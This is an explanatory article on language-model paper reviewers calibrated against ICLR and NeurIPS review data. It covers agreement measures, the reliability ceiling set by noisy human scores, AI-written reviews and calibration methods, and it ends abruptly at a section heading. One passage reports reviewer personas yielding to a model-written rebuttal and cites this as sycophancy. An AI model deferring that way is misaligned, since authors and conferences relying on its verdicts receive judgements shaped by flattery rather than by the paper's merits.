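# Language-model paper reviewers calibrated on conference review data

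## What is a language-model paper reviewer, and what is it compared with?

A language-model paper reviewer, or automated reviewer, is a system in which a large language model reads a research paper and, like a human referee, returns a written review with scores, a verdict to accept or reject, or both. The simplest version is a single prompt that contains the paper and a conference's review form. Some developers also train a model on past reviews, or let it search the literature before it scores the paper. Authors use these systems to get comments on a draft, and conferences have started to run them too. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence attached an AI-generated review to every main-track submission in its 2026 edition, according to Guo's *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026).

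Researchers mostly evaluate such a reviewer by comparing it with people. They give the model papers that human referees have already judged, hide the outcome, and measure how closely its scores and verdicts match the referees'. This requires a large public record of papers, reviews and decisions, including rejected papers. OpenReview, a website where several machine learning conferences publish their reviews and decisions, provides one for that field.

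### The path of a submission

Conferences fill much of the role in machine learning that journals fill in other sciences, and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is among the largest. For the 2027 conference, ICLR's guidelines required authors to upload papers to OpenReview by 16 September 2026, with at most nine pages of main text and no author names. Reviewing is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not see each other's identities. Papers usually had three reviewers this year, and each reviewer filled in a form with comments and scores.

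On 5 November the reviews went online, unsigned but open to anyone. The authors could then post a written answer (the rebuttal) and upload a revised version, and reviewers could change their scores in response. The reviewers then continue the discussion in private with an area chair, the senior researcher who handles the paper. The area chair weighs the reviews, the rebuttal and the discussion. According to ICLR's guide for senior area chairs, they keep decisions consistent across area chairs and take the most difficult borderline papers to the program chairs, who run the conference. Decisions on the 2027 papers are due on 16 December 2026. Because these decisions are not an average of the scores, an automated reviewer has to match both the mean of the human scores (the target score) and the final decision.

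After decisions are out, ICLR keeps the reviews of every paper public on OpenReview and shows the authors' names, even for rejected and withdrawn papers. It has done this since it began open reviewing, which is why it became the usual test bed. Testing a model only on accepted papers cannot show whether it would reject a bad one. *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)* (Kang, Ammar and colleagues, 2018) presented the first public collection of reviews for research. The collection had 2,420 accepted papers from NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, but no rejected ones. Its ICLR material was far smaller but included 172 accepted and 255 rejected papers.

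ICLR (2026) reports 19,525 valid submissions to its 2026 conference. Of these, 13,763 reached a decision, with 5,355 accepted and 8,408 rejected. Most of the others were withdrawn. The conference's stated acceptance rate of 27.4% is a share of all submissions, and the rate among decided papers is 39%. These rates matter for testing because a program that rejects everything would be right on 61% of decided papers, or on 73% of all submissions if withdrawn papers and those rejected without review count as rejected.

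The ICLR 2026 scores date from before the rebuttal, and AI probably wrote some of the reviews. During the discussion period, someone exploited OpenReview's programming interface and released the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs. After reports of threats and collusion, ICLR reset all scores to their values before the rebuttal and gave each paper a new area chair. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reported that Pangram, a company that makes AI-text detectors, classed 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, but if that figure is roughly right, anyone who compares a model with the 2026 "human" scores is partly comparing it with other models.

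### The review form

Besides the written comments, a reviewer for ICLR 2026 entered five numbers. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, describe them roughly as follows:

- Soundness: whether the evidence supports the claims, and whether the theory and experiments are technically correct.
- Presentation: how clearly the paper communicates its ideas, methods and results.
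- Contribution: whether the paper gives the ICLR community new, relevant and sufficiently valuable knowledge.
- Rating: the overall recommendation, on a scale from 0 to 10.
- Confidence: how sure the reviewers are of their own evaluation, given how well they know the topic.

The contribution item is meant to capture significance, or how much the work matters to later research. It corresponds to the last of four questions that ICLR's reviewer guide tells reviewers to answer before making a recommendation: "What is the significance of the work?" According to the guide, a paper can be valuable without beating the best existing results. But reviewers can enter the same number for different reasons, one because the paper is novel and another because it is useful. They also enter it within weeks of first reading the paper, when hardly anyone has had time to build on the work.

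Most comparisons use the overall rating. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez drew 300 papers from ICLR 2026, a third rejected, a third accepted as posters and a third chosen for talks, which are a higher honour. The median of the papers' mean human ratings was 4.0 for rejected papers, 5.33 for posters and 6.5 for talks, a gap of only 2.5 points between the lowest and highest groups.

The review form also changes, so raw scores from different years are not comparable without conversion. For 2027, the three sub-scores run from 1 to 3 and the rating runs from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). In Guo's count of 125,031 initial reviews using the new scale, 18.9% had a rating of 1, 57.5% a 2, 22.1% a 3 and 1.5% a 4.

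### From PeerRead to the first AI Scientist

Attempts to predict reviewers' decisions predate the models that now write reviews. Kang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on features that a program can count or look up, such as the number of equations or the length of the title. On ICLR 2017 papers, their best classifier was right 65.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for rejecting every paper. When they removed one feature at a time, accuracy fell by 5.4 percentage points without whether the paper has an appendix, 3.8 without the number of theorems, and 3.5 without whether the abstract contains "state of the art".

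None of these classifiers could follow an argument. Kang and colleagues suggested that they may have succeeded because their features correlate with paper quality or because those features bias reviewers, but the data did not settle which. They also used 275 reviews from a 2017 computational linguistics conference to examine what human reviewers seemed to reward. The overall recommendation correlated at 0.59 with "substance" (the amount of work, on that form), 0.42 with clarity and 0.16 with impact. The sample is small and includes only reviews whose writers agreed to share them, so the exact values deserve little weight, but their order is evidence against treating the overall score as a measure of importance.

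Neural networks then replaced hand-picked features. *Capability-Aware Early-Stage Research Idea Evaluation* (2026) lists later systems, including a network from 2022 with an accuracy of 65.33%.

GPT-4 changed the task in 2023 because it could take in most of a paper and write a review without training on reviews. In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had it write comments, without scores, on 3,096 papers from Nature-family journals and 1,709 from ICLR, and compared its points with those of human reviewers. On the ICLR papers, 39% of its points overlapped with those of an individual reviewer, compared with 35% between two human reviewers. They also sent GPT-4's comments to 308 researchers who had volunteered their own papers, and 57% found them helpful or very helpful.

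*OpenReviewer*, a manuscript submitted to ICLR 2024, added scores and found that GPT-4's were higher than those of human reviewers. Human reviewers had given ICLR 2023 papers an average of 5.88, while GPT-4, prompted with the paper and the review form, gave 7.21. Adding the reviewer guide raised the mean to 7.58. The mean fell to 4.61 when the prompt also included the area chairs' guidelines, which state what share of papers the conference expects to accept. Adding the previous year's score statistics brought it to 5.56. The average came close to the human one because the prompt now included information about scoring habits, with no change to its information about the papers themselves.

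Another test is to ask people which review they prefer. In *AI-Driven Review Systems* (2024), Tyser, Segev and colleagues showed five experts pairs of anonymous reviews for 150 papers, and GPT-4 Turbo ranked slightly above the human reviewers. Such preferences are easy to sway. In slides for NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025), Nihar Shah, who studies peer review at Carnegie Mellon University, described a randomized trial in which researchers rated reviews on a seven-point scale. Reviews padded with useless text averaged 4.29, compared with 3.73 for the originals.

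Also in 2024, The AI Scientist, a system that carries machine learning research from idea to finished manuscript, used a reviewer built on GPT-4o to grade its own papers. The reviewer was checked against ICLR decisions, and agreement with OpenReview data became the evidence for trusting a grader inside automated research. Later studies tested newer models. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and Guo's twenty models include GPT-6.1 Sol, three versions of Gemini 4, and Claude Opus 5.5.

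### Measures of agreement

Suppose a conference accepted 30 of 100 papers. A model accepts 24 of those 30 and 28 of the 70 that the conference rejected. If we treat the conference's decisions as correct, the model and a program that rejects every paper have the values below.

| Measure | What it is | The model | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that match the conference's | 66/100 = 0.66 | 0.70 |
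| False positive rate | Share of rejected papers that the model accepts | 28/70 = 0.40 | 0 |
| False negative rate | Share of accepted papers that the model rejects | 6/30 = 0.20 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the shares judged correctly among accepted and among rejected papers | (0.80 + 0.60)/2 = 0.70 | 0.50 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision (24 of the model's 52 acceptances were right) and recall (it found 24 of 30) | 0.59 | 0 |
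| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that is possible | (0.66 − 0.492)/(1 − 0.492) = 0.33 | 0 |

The model is less accurate than a program that rejects every paper without reading it. This always-reject program has high accuracy because the conference rejects most papers, and the model's accuracy means little without that baseline for comparison. Balanced accuracy removes the advantage, since any program that gives every paper the same verdict scores 0.50. F1 ignores the 42 correct rejections, so a program that accepts every paper would still score 0.46. Kappa adjusts for chance agreement, which is calculated from how often the conference and the model each accept papers. The conference accepts 30% and the model 52%, so random verdicts at those rates would agree on 0.30 × 0.52 + 0.70 × 0.48 = 0.492 of the papers.

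All six measures require a verdict, and therefore a threshold, but the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) requires only scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting half. A coin flip gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Adding two points to every score would not change the AUC, but it could sharply reduce accuracy at a fixed threshold.

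Rank correlation compares the model's ranking of papers with the ranking from human scores instead of with decisions. Spearman's rho runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of papers and d is the difference between a paper's two ranks. If reviewers rank five of the hundred papers A, B, C, D, E and the model ranks them B, A, C, E, D, four papers are each off by one place, so Σd² is 4 and rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

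Some studies instead measure how close the model's scores are to human scores. *Style over Substance?* (2026) rescales scores to run from 0 to 1 and subtracts the difference between the model's score and the human score from 1. A reviewer that gave every paper the average score would do well on this measure but be useless for choosing between papers. Conversely, a model can score papers far too high and still partly separate accepted papers from rejected ones. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), human reviewers gave ICLR 2026 papers a mean score of 4.3 and GPT-5 gave 6.8, yet GPT-5 reproduced about half of the gap between human scores for accepted and rejected papers. Llama and Qwen models gave a mean of 7.9 and showed almost no gap.

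### What a match could mean

All these measures treat the reviewers' scores or the conference's decision as correct. Shah objects that past scores are subjective and biased, and may not reflect the purpose of peer review, which he says is to keep published research rigorous and to pick out the more interesting or better work. *Style over Substance?* also warns that a model can agree with human evaluations and still have systematic biases about language.

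The central question about automated reviewers is whether a model that matches human scores has learned to judge a paper's significance or to apply reviewing conventions. Two automated reviewers could both have the balanced accuracy of 0.70 from the example, with one working out what a result would change for later research if it held up. The other could have learned what reviewers customarily reward or punish regardless of significance, such as whether a paper has the expected sections, enough datasets, an appendix and a suitably confident tone. Significance and convention may go together often enough in past ICLR papers for both reviewers to reach the same accuracy.

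## How consistent are the human scores that serve as the target?

Human scores are harder for an automated reviewer to match when they depend heavily on who reviewed the paper. NeurIPS measured this dependence in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees.

### Two committees for the same papers

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the experiment they ran as program chairs in 2014. They picked 170 of 1,678 submissions at random, split the reviewers into two random groups, and divided the area chairs by hand so that both groups had the necessary expertise. Authors of a chosen paper wrote two rebuttals, and the conference accepted the paper if either committee wanted it. Four papers dropped out, which left 166:

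| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Committee 2 rejected 21 of the 43 papers that Committee 1 accepted (49%), and Committee 1 rejected 22 of the 44 that Committee 2 accepted (50%), so about half of the accepted papers would have been different with another committee. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would disagree on 37.5% of them and reject 75% of each other's choices. The human committees agreed more often than that, but their rejection rates are rough estimates because each committee accepted so few papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that the chance that a second committee would also accept an accepted paper is between 38% and 64%.

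The 2021 experiment, which later studies use as a human benchmark for automated reviewers, was about five times as large as the 2014 one. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the organisers duplicated 882 papers and assigned each to its own pair of committees, instead of dividing the whole conference in two. The committees disagreed on 203 papers (23.0%), and when one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time. These figures imply that each side accepted about 23% of the papers. If both committees had accepted papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 35% of papers, and each would have rejected 77% of the papers the other accepted. Decisions were about as repeatable as in 2014, even though the conference had grown several times over.

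Committee 2 made the same decision as Committee 1 on 123 of 166 papers. A program that rejected every paper would have matched Committee 1 equally often, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, compared with 0.67 for Committee 2.

### Reliability and the ceiling on agreement

Scores contain more information than verdicts. A standard measure of their consistency is reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between papers rather than between reviewers of the same paper. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) calculates reliability for 8,655 submissions to ICLR 2025. It was 0.327 for a single reviewer's score and 0.663 for the mean score of a paper's reviewers, who numbered 4.05 on average.

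The second number follows from the first. Suppose a reviewer's score is t + e, where t is the average that the paper would get from a very large number of reviewers and e is this reviewer's departure from it. Let T be the variance of t across papers and E the variance of e. The reliability of one score is then r₁ = T/(T + E). If reviewers depart from t independently, averaging k of them leaves T unchanged and divides E by k, so the reliability of the mean is

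r_k = T/(T + E/k) = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁).

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. With r₁ = 0.327 and k = 4.05, it gives 1.324/1.997 = 0.663. Eight reviewers per paper would raise the figure only to about 0.80.

An automated reviewer is given the paper but no information about who else will review it, so its scores can follow t but can match the e of particular reviewers only by luck. Its covariance with the target score therefore comes entirely from t. The target's standard deviation is 1/√r_k times that of t, so the model's correlation with the target is its correlation with t multiplied by √r_k. A model that reproduced t perfectly would reach a correlation of only √0.663, or about 0.81. Huang and Zhou also apply this limit to rank correlations, where it is approximate.

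The NeurIPS experiments suggest that 0.81 is somewhat too high. The correlation between the mean scores of two independent committees, which estimates r_k, was 0.55 in 2014. In 2021 it was 0.575 for initial scores and 0.586 for final ones. These values put the ceiling between 0.74 and 0.77. Some of the gap may reflect real differences between the conferences and years. But reviewers of the same ICLR paper can also read each other's comments and revise their scores, which makes them agree more than independent reviewers would.

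A similar gap appears within the 2014 data. Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model that first removes each reviewer's general harshness or leniency. It attributed about half of the remaining variance to the paper and half to the reviewer's individual opinion. They regard this split as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between committees. However, one half is the reliability of a single reviewer's score, from which the Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.75 for the mean of three reviewers.

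Noise in the human scores limits how well a model can correlate with them, so a model should be judged against that ceiling rather than against 1. A model whose scores correlate at 0.6 with those of ICLR 2025 has reached about three quarters of what is possible. The ceiling also depends on which papers are in the sample. Huang and Zhou drew 232 papers spread over the whole range of scores, which raised the ceiling to 0.951 because the papers differed more while reviewers' disagreements stayed about the same size. Their best single-run result was 0.422 on that sample and 0.204 on all 11,513 scored submissions, or 44.4% and 25.1% of the respective ceilings. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and gave it only titles and abstracts, so these figures don't show what current models can do. But they show that a model can fall much further below the ceiling than noise in the human scores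 can explain.

The ceiling is also much higher than what a single reviewer achieves. In Huang and Zhou's data, one human reviewer's score correlated at 0.445 with the mean of the paper's other reviewers. The formula predicts nearly the same value, since the others' mean has a reliability of about 0.60 and √(0.327 × 0.60) is 0.44. The correlation is low because both the single score and the mean are noisy. A model could therefore agree with the target better than any one reviewer does and still correlate far from perfectly with t.

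Noise also cannot explain score inflation, such as a model's average being two points too high, because reviewers' random departures from t cancel out over thousands of papers. The ceiling applies only to agreement with t, the score reviewers would give on average, which includes any habits most of them share. If most reviewers mark papers down for lacking a fourth dataset, a model at the ceiling would have learned to do the same.

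### Noise or difference of judgement

The formula treats e as noise, but e includes everything that reviewers of a paper do not share: carelessness, mood, expertise, and considered opinions about what matters. The organisers of the 2021 experiment asked area chairs why committees had reached different verdicts. In 48% of cases the paper was borderline, so a small difference in opinion could change the verdict. In others, one committee had noticed a flaw that the other had missed, or the two disagreed about the value of the contribution. More careful reading could catch a missed flaw, but when committees disagree about value, there may be no mistake to correct.

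Cortes and Lawrence suspect that some of the inconsistency comes from reviewers combining rigour, clarity, originality and significance into one score with different weights. They suggest scoring these separately and letting the program committee decide how to combine them. Reviewers in 2014 already rated impact separately, choosing between work that could have a major impact and work that was unlikely to have much. The two committees' average impact ratings correlated at only 0.27, compared with 0.55 for the overall quality score and 0.39 for reviewers' confidence. A two-way choice is coarser than a ten-point scale, which lowers the correlation somewhat. Still, reviewers seem to agree less about a paper's likely impact than about its quality, and quality scores for accepted papers did not correlate with later citations. If the same holds at ICLR, the target score contains less information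 about significance than about qualities that reviewers agree on more easily.

More agreement would not necessarily be better. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both accepted papers for their long reference lists would be perfectly consistent but wrong. They add that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, varied mistakes may do less harm because they do not shut out the same kind of paper every time. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, likewise call disagreement among experts an important feature of peer review because it gives senior committee members several perspectives to weigh. This argument is a good defence of disagreements about a paper's value, but it is much weaker when verdicts differ because only some reviewers checked the proof.

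Averaging reviewers' ratings hides their disagreement. A paper with ratings of 2, 2 and 8 has the same target score as one with 4, 4 and 4. The first may be an unusual idea that only one reviewer had the background to appreciate, or a bad paper with one lenient reviewer. Training or testing a model on the mean does not distinguish between these two cases.

### Machine-written reviews in the target

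The figure of 21% for AI-generated reviews at ICLR 2026 comes from Pangram's own analysis, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025). Its detector graded reviews on a five-level scale from fully human-written to fully AI-generated, and classed 15,899 as fully AI-generated. More than half of all reviews showed signs of some AI involvement. The detector classed no reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, as fully AI-generated. ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output.

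The count of AI-generated reviews depends heavily on the detector. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, ran two other detectors on ICLR reviews. One flagged 17.8% of reviews for the 2025 conference, 44.6% for 2026 and 62.7% for 2027, while the other flagged between 15.9% and 16.8% in all three years. The detector with the higher counts also flags 39.5% of human reviews that a model has only polished, so its counts probably include many reviews in which the opinions are the reviewer's own. For 2023, both detectors flagged only 0.1%. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated that models wrote or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of review text at the first conferences after ChatGPT's release.

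Not every recent change in reviews is due to language models. In *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model rate the explicit reasoning in ICLR reviews on a five-point scale. The mean was 3.03 in both 2021 and 2022, 2.91 in 2023 and 2.80 in 2025. ChatGPT can't have caused the 2023 drop, because reviews for that year's conference were due before it came out.

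Detectors only classify text, so a review flagged as AI-generated may still carry a score the reviewer chose. There is some evidence that models influence the scores too. Emi found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores. Models may be inflating the scores, or lenient reviewers may use AI more. Baumann and colleagues studied 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had at least one fully AI-generated review and at least one other review. The average score from the other reviews predicted the conference's decision with an AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.710 for the AI-generated ones. Part of this gap is probably due to averaging, since most of these papers would have had more human reviews than AI-generated ones.

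*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment run with the organisers of ICML, another large machine learning conference. The experiment gives better evidence about cause and effect, though on a narrower question. ICML had two policies for reviewers in 2026. The conservative policy prohibited all use of language models, while the permissive one allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Among 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers moved a random tenth to the conservative one. Those papers had a mean score of 3.31 on a six-point scale and an acceptance rate of 27.0%, compared with 3.32 and 26.5% for the rest.

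The organisers also randomly assigned a policy to reviewers who were willing to work under either one. On 940 papers reviewed by both groups, the average difference in scores between the groups was 0.002 points (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071).

Many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative policy reported using a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one prohibited use. Pangram's detector classed 48.2% of the sampled reviews from reviewers randomly assigned to the conservative policy as human-written, compared with 35.4% from the permissive group. So the policy changed behaviour, but perhaps for only about 13% of reviewers, in which case an average shift of half a point in their scores would still fit within the confidence interval. Kim and colleagues accordingly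 describe their result as the effect of assigning a policy, not of using a model. The result is reassuring about letting reviewers polish their reviews with a model, but it is much weaker evidence about reviews written entirely by a model, which both policies prohibited.

Gusev looked at whether reviewers of the same paper still notice different things. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, split each review into criticisms and grouped those that described the same problem. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share, divided by the number in the review that raises fewer. At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. A third review added an average of 6.12 new problems to those in the first two for 2026 and 5.46 for 2027, although the reviews contained as many criticisms as before.

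Language models seem to be part of the reason overlap rose. For 2026 and 2027 combined, two reviews of the same paper overlapped 4.5 percentage points more when both were flagged for language-model use than when neither was. Similar wording explains little of this, since overlap rose by only 0.9 points when Gusev had a model rewrite old human reviews from outlines of their points. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have used a model without being detected. ICLR's 2027 form also began asking for "critical" weaknesses, which could direct reviewers to the same main problems. Overlap also rose in the latest rounds of NeurIPS and ICML, but by much less.

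Gusev measured criticisms, not scores. If scores are converging in the same way, reliability becomes harder to interpret, because the Spearman-Brown formula assumes that reviewers depart from t independently. When two reviewers of a paper consult the same model, its mistakes enter both scores and are counted as agreement about the paper. This would raise measured reliability, and the apparent ceiling with it, even if reviewers judged the papers no better. An automated reviewer built on that model would also match the target more closely, because it would make the same mistakes.

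## How does a model turn a paper into a score, and how is the score calibrated?

In March 2026 *Nature* published a new version of The AI Scientist, together with the program that grades its papers. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, call this program the Automated Reviewer. It uses o4-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper reasoning models from 2025, with no further training. To review a paper, it goes through five steps:

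1. The program takes the PDF of the manuscript and puts its content into a prompt.
2. The prompt casts the model as an AI researcher reviewing for a prestigious machine learning venue and supplies the reviewer guidelines of NeurIPS.
3. The model answers in JSON, a format with named fields that other programs can read. The fields include a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions, limitations, ethical concerns, scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, an overall score from 1 to 10, the model's confidence, and a preliminary verdict.
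4. The program repeats this until it has five independent reviews.
5. The model takes the role of area chair, reads all five reviews, looks for a consensus and makes the final decision in a meta-review.

All five reviews come from the same model and prompt. Combining them reduces random variation between runs but doesn't remove mistakes the model makes every time.

The guidelines come from NeurIPS, but Lu and colleagues tested the verdicts on ICLR papers. On papers from 2025, which are too recent to be in the model's training data, the Automated Reviewer had a balanced accuracy of 66%. It rejected 17% of the papers ICLR had accepted and accepted 52% of those ICLR had rejected. ICLR had accepted 44% of the papers in this test, so these error rates imply that the Automated Reviewer accepted about 66% and applied a much lower standard than the conference.

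### The 2024 version and its threshold

*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes the first version of this reviewer. GPT-4o read text extracted from the PDF and followed the NeurIPS guidelines. The prompt included one example review from ICLR's 2022 reviewer guidelines. The model then reread and revised its review over five rounds, a technique called self-reflection. On 500 ICLR 2022 papers, the example and self-reflection each raised accuracy by about two percentage points. Combining five reviews made the results less variable but no more accurate.

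The 2024 version also had a second way of reaching a verdict. The model gave one with each review, but the developers could ignore it and accept every paper whose overall score reached a threshold. The effect was large:

| Model | Rule for accepting | Accepted papers it rejected | Rejected papers it accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Model's own verdict | 76% | 4% | 0.60 |
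| GPT-4o | Score of at least 6 | 39% | 31% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Model's own verdict | 94% | 1% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Score of at least 6 | 60% | 22% | 0.59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Model's own verdict | 0% | 95% | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Score of at least 8 | 61% | 20% | 0.59 |

GPT-4o's own verdicts were much too strict. The error rates imply that it accepted about 12% of the papers, while ICLR accepted roughly 40%. With a threshold of 6, close to the average score of accepted papers, it accepted about 43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted about 97% by its own verdicts, and its scores were so high that the developers had to set the threshold at 8. They seem to have chosen the thresholds on the same 500 papers they used to measure accuracy, so the balanced accuracies after calibration are probably slightly too high.

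The threshold did not change how the models read the papers. It even lowered GPT-4o's plain accuracy from 70% to 66%, because most papers in the sample had been rejected and a strict reviewer gets those right.

### Training on OpenReview data

A prompted reviewer has only the information about a conference that comes from its prompt and the model's general training. Fine-tuning adds much more by continuing the model's training on past papers and their reviews. The training makes the model more likely to produce the text that reviewers wrote, including the digits in the score fields. The model learns what reviewers tend to criticise, how they phrase it, and how often they give a 3 or an 8.

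*CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained a reviewer model, CycleReviewer, on 4,189 papers from ICLR 2024 to provide rewards for a model that writes papers. CycleReviewer writes several reviews of each paper, from the harshest reviewer to the most generous, and then a senior reviewer's decision. The paper's score is the average of the simulated reviewers' scores. Because CycleReviewer imitates whole sets of reviews, it can also learn how much reviewers of the same paper usually differ.

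Idahl and Ahmadi built *OpenReviewer* (2024) by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 79,000 ICLR and NeurIPS reviews written since 2022. It is separate from the prompt-based GPT-4 system of the same name by Tyser and colleagues. Idahl and Ahmadi kept only reviews whose writers reported high confidence, and used the earliest version of each paper they could find, since later versions often contain changes made in response to the reviews. On 400 new papers, the model's average score was 5.4 out of 10, the same as the human average. Four general models given the same papers and prompt averaged between 6.9 and 8.1. The fine-tuned model's scores differed from the human mean by 0.96 points on average, compared with 2.34 for GPT-4o.

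This improvement is weaker evidence of judgement than it appears. GPT-4o's average was 7.7, so score inflation of 2.3 points accounts for nearly all of its error. Giving every paper the human average of 5.4 would also have done about as well as the fine-tuned model. The human scores had a standard deviation of 1.2, and the average distance from the mean in a roughly normal distribution is 0.8 standard deviations, so the average error would have been about 0.96. The fine-tuned model does more than repeat the average, because its scores vary almost as much as the human ones. To vary that much and still be this close to the human means, its scores must correlate with them at roughly 0.4.

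Zhu, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *DeepReview*, wanted a model to learn the reasoning behind a score as well as the score. Published reviews contain little of that reasoning, so they had other language models write it for 13,378 ICLR papers from 2024 and 2025. The added text has three stages:

- A novelty check, in which one model asks three questions about the paper and a search system answers them from the ten most relevant of about 60 retrieved papers.
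- A combined review, in which a model merges the human reviews and uses the authors' rebuttals to turn criticisms into suggestions.
- A reliability check, in which a model looks for evidence in the paper for each criticism and assigns it a confidence level.

They then trained a 14-billion-parameter model, DeepReviewer, to produce these stages followed by the score. The models that wrote the training text had access to the human reviews, and the novelty reports include works that the reviewers cited, so DeepReviewer learned from explanations of verdicts that were already known. Running all the stages instead of going straight to the score raised its rank correlation with human scores from 0.326 to 0.355, but produced almost five times as much text.

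Zhu and colleagues compared DeepReviewer with CycleReviewer and with several untrained models, of which DeepSeek-R1 ordered papers best. On ICLR 2025 papers they obtained these results:

| Reviewer | Review data used in training | Mean squared error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 with The AI Scientist's prompts | None | 4.77 | 0.32 |
| CycleReviewer (70B) | ICLR 2024 | 2.43 | 0.27 |
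| DeepReviewer (14B) | ICLR 2024 and 2025 | 1.34 | 0.40 |

CycleReviewer's squared error was half that of DeepSeek-R1, but it ranked the papers slightly less accurately. DeepReviewer improved on both, but its error fell by 72% while its rank correlation rose by only 0.08. Human mean scores at ICLR 2025 had a standard deviation of 1.16, so giving every paper the average score would produce a mean squared error of about 1.35, almost the same as DeepReviewer's. Fine-tuning clearly teaches a model the range where human scores fall, but it seems to add much less to the model's ability to tell better papers from worse ones.

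### Regression, personas and comparisons

Stanford's Agentic Reviewer takes far less from the conference data. Jiang and Ng, in *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, describe how it converts a PDF to text, searches arXiv for related work, summarises the most relevant papers and writes a review with those summaries at hand. The model does not choose the overall score. It scores the paper on seven qualities: originality, the importance of the question, support for the claims, soundness of the experiments, clarity, value to the research community, and placement in prior work. A linear regression then combines the seven:

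score = b₀ + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + … + b₇s₇

Jiang and Ng fitted the eight coefficients on 150 ICLR 2025 submissions and tested the result on 147 others. Least-squares regression makes the average fitted score equal to the average human score on the training papers, so those scores are not inflated overall. It also makes the fitted scores vary less than the human ones. If the two correlate at 0.5, the fitted scores have half the spread of the human scores, so the formula will rarely give a very high or very low score.

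The coefficients measure how much each quality contributes to predicting reviewers' scores. Two of the seven qualities, importance and value to the community, are close in meaning to significance. If reviewers give those qualities little weight in practice, the regression will too, however well the language model judges them.

Using reviewer personas requires no fitting. *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) gives gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the ICLR guidelines and a series of personas to adopt. The theorist looks for formal rigour, the empiricist for strong experiments and the pedagogical reviewer for clear explanation. The critical persona leans towards rejection and the permissive one towards acceptance. A metareviewer checks the personas' claims against the paper and makes the decision.

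On 1,963 ICLR 2025 papers, a neutral persona had a balanced accuracy of 71.5%. Changing one instruction about strictness lowered this to 50.1% for a critical persona and 50.3% for a permissive one, about what a reviewer would get by giving every paper the same verdict. The F1 scores of the theorist, empiricist and pedagogical personas fell by 5 to 9 points when they were given a model-written author rebuttal. Jiang and Ng cite this as a risk of sycophancy, the tendency of models to defer to whoever they are talking to.

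Another approach avoids scores altogether and asks which of two papers is better. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Replication to Redesign*, had GPT-4o-mini compare random pairs from 7,158 ICLR 2024 submissions. They turned the answers into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each paper i a quality βᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(−(βᵢ − βⱼ))).

A paper whose β is one unit higher than another's should win 73% of their comparisons. Fitting finds the values of β that make the observed results most probable. It can rank every paper even though most pairs are never compared. Zhang and colleagues needed less than 2% of the 25.6 million possible pairs.

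Zhang and colleagues chose comparisons because evaluators are generally more reliable at picking the better of two items than at giving each an absolute score. When they had the same model rate papers individually, most ratings were 6 or 7, which did little to distinguish the papers. A ranking has no natural cutoff for acceptance, so they accepted the same share of papers as the conference had. That acceptance rate is the only thing the method takes from the conference data.

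### Five procedures on the same papers

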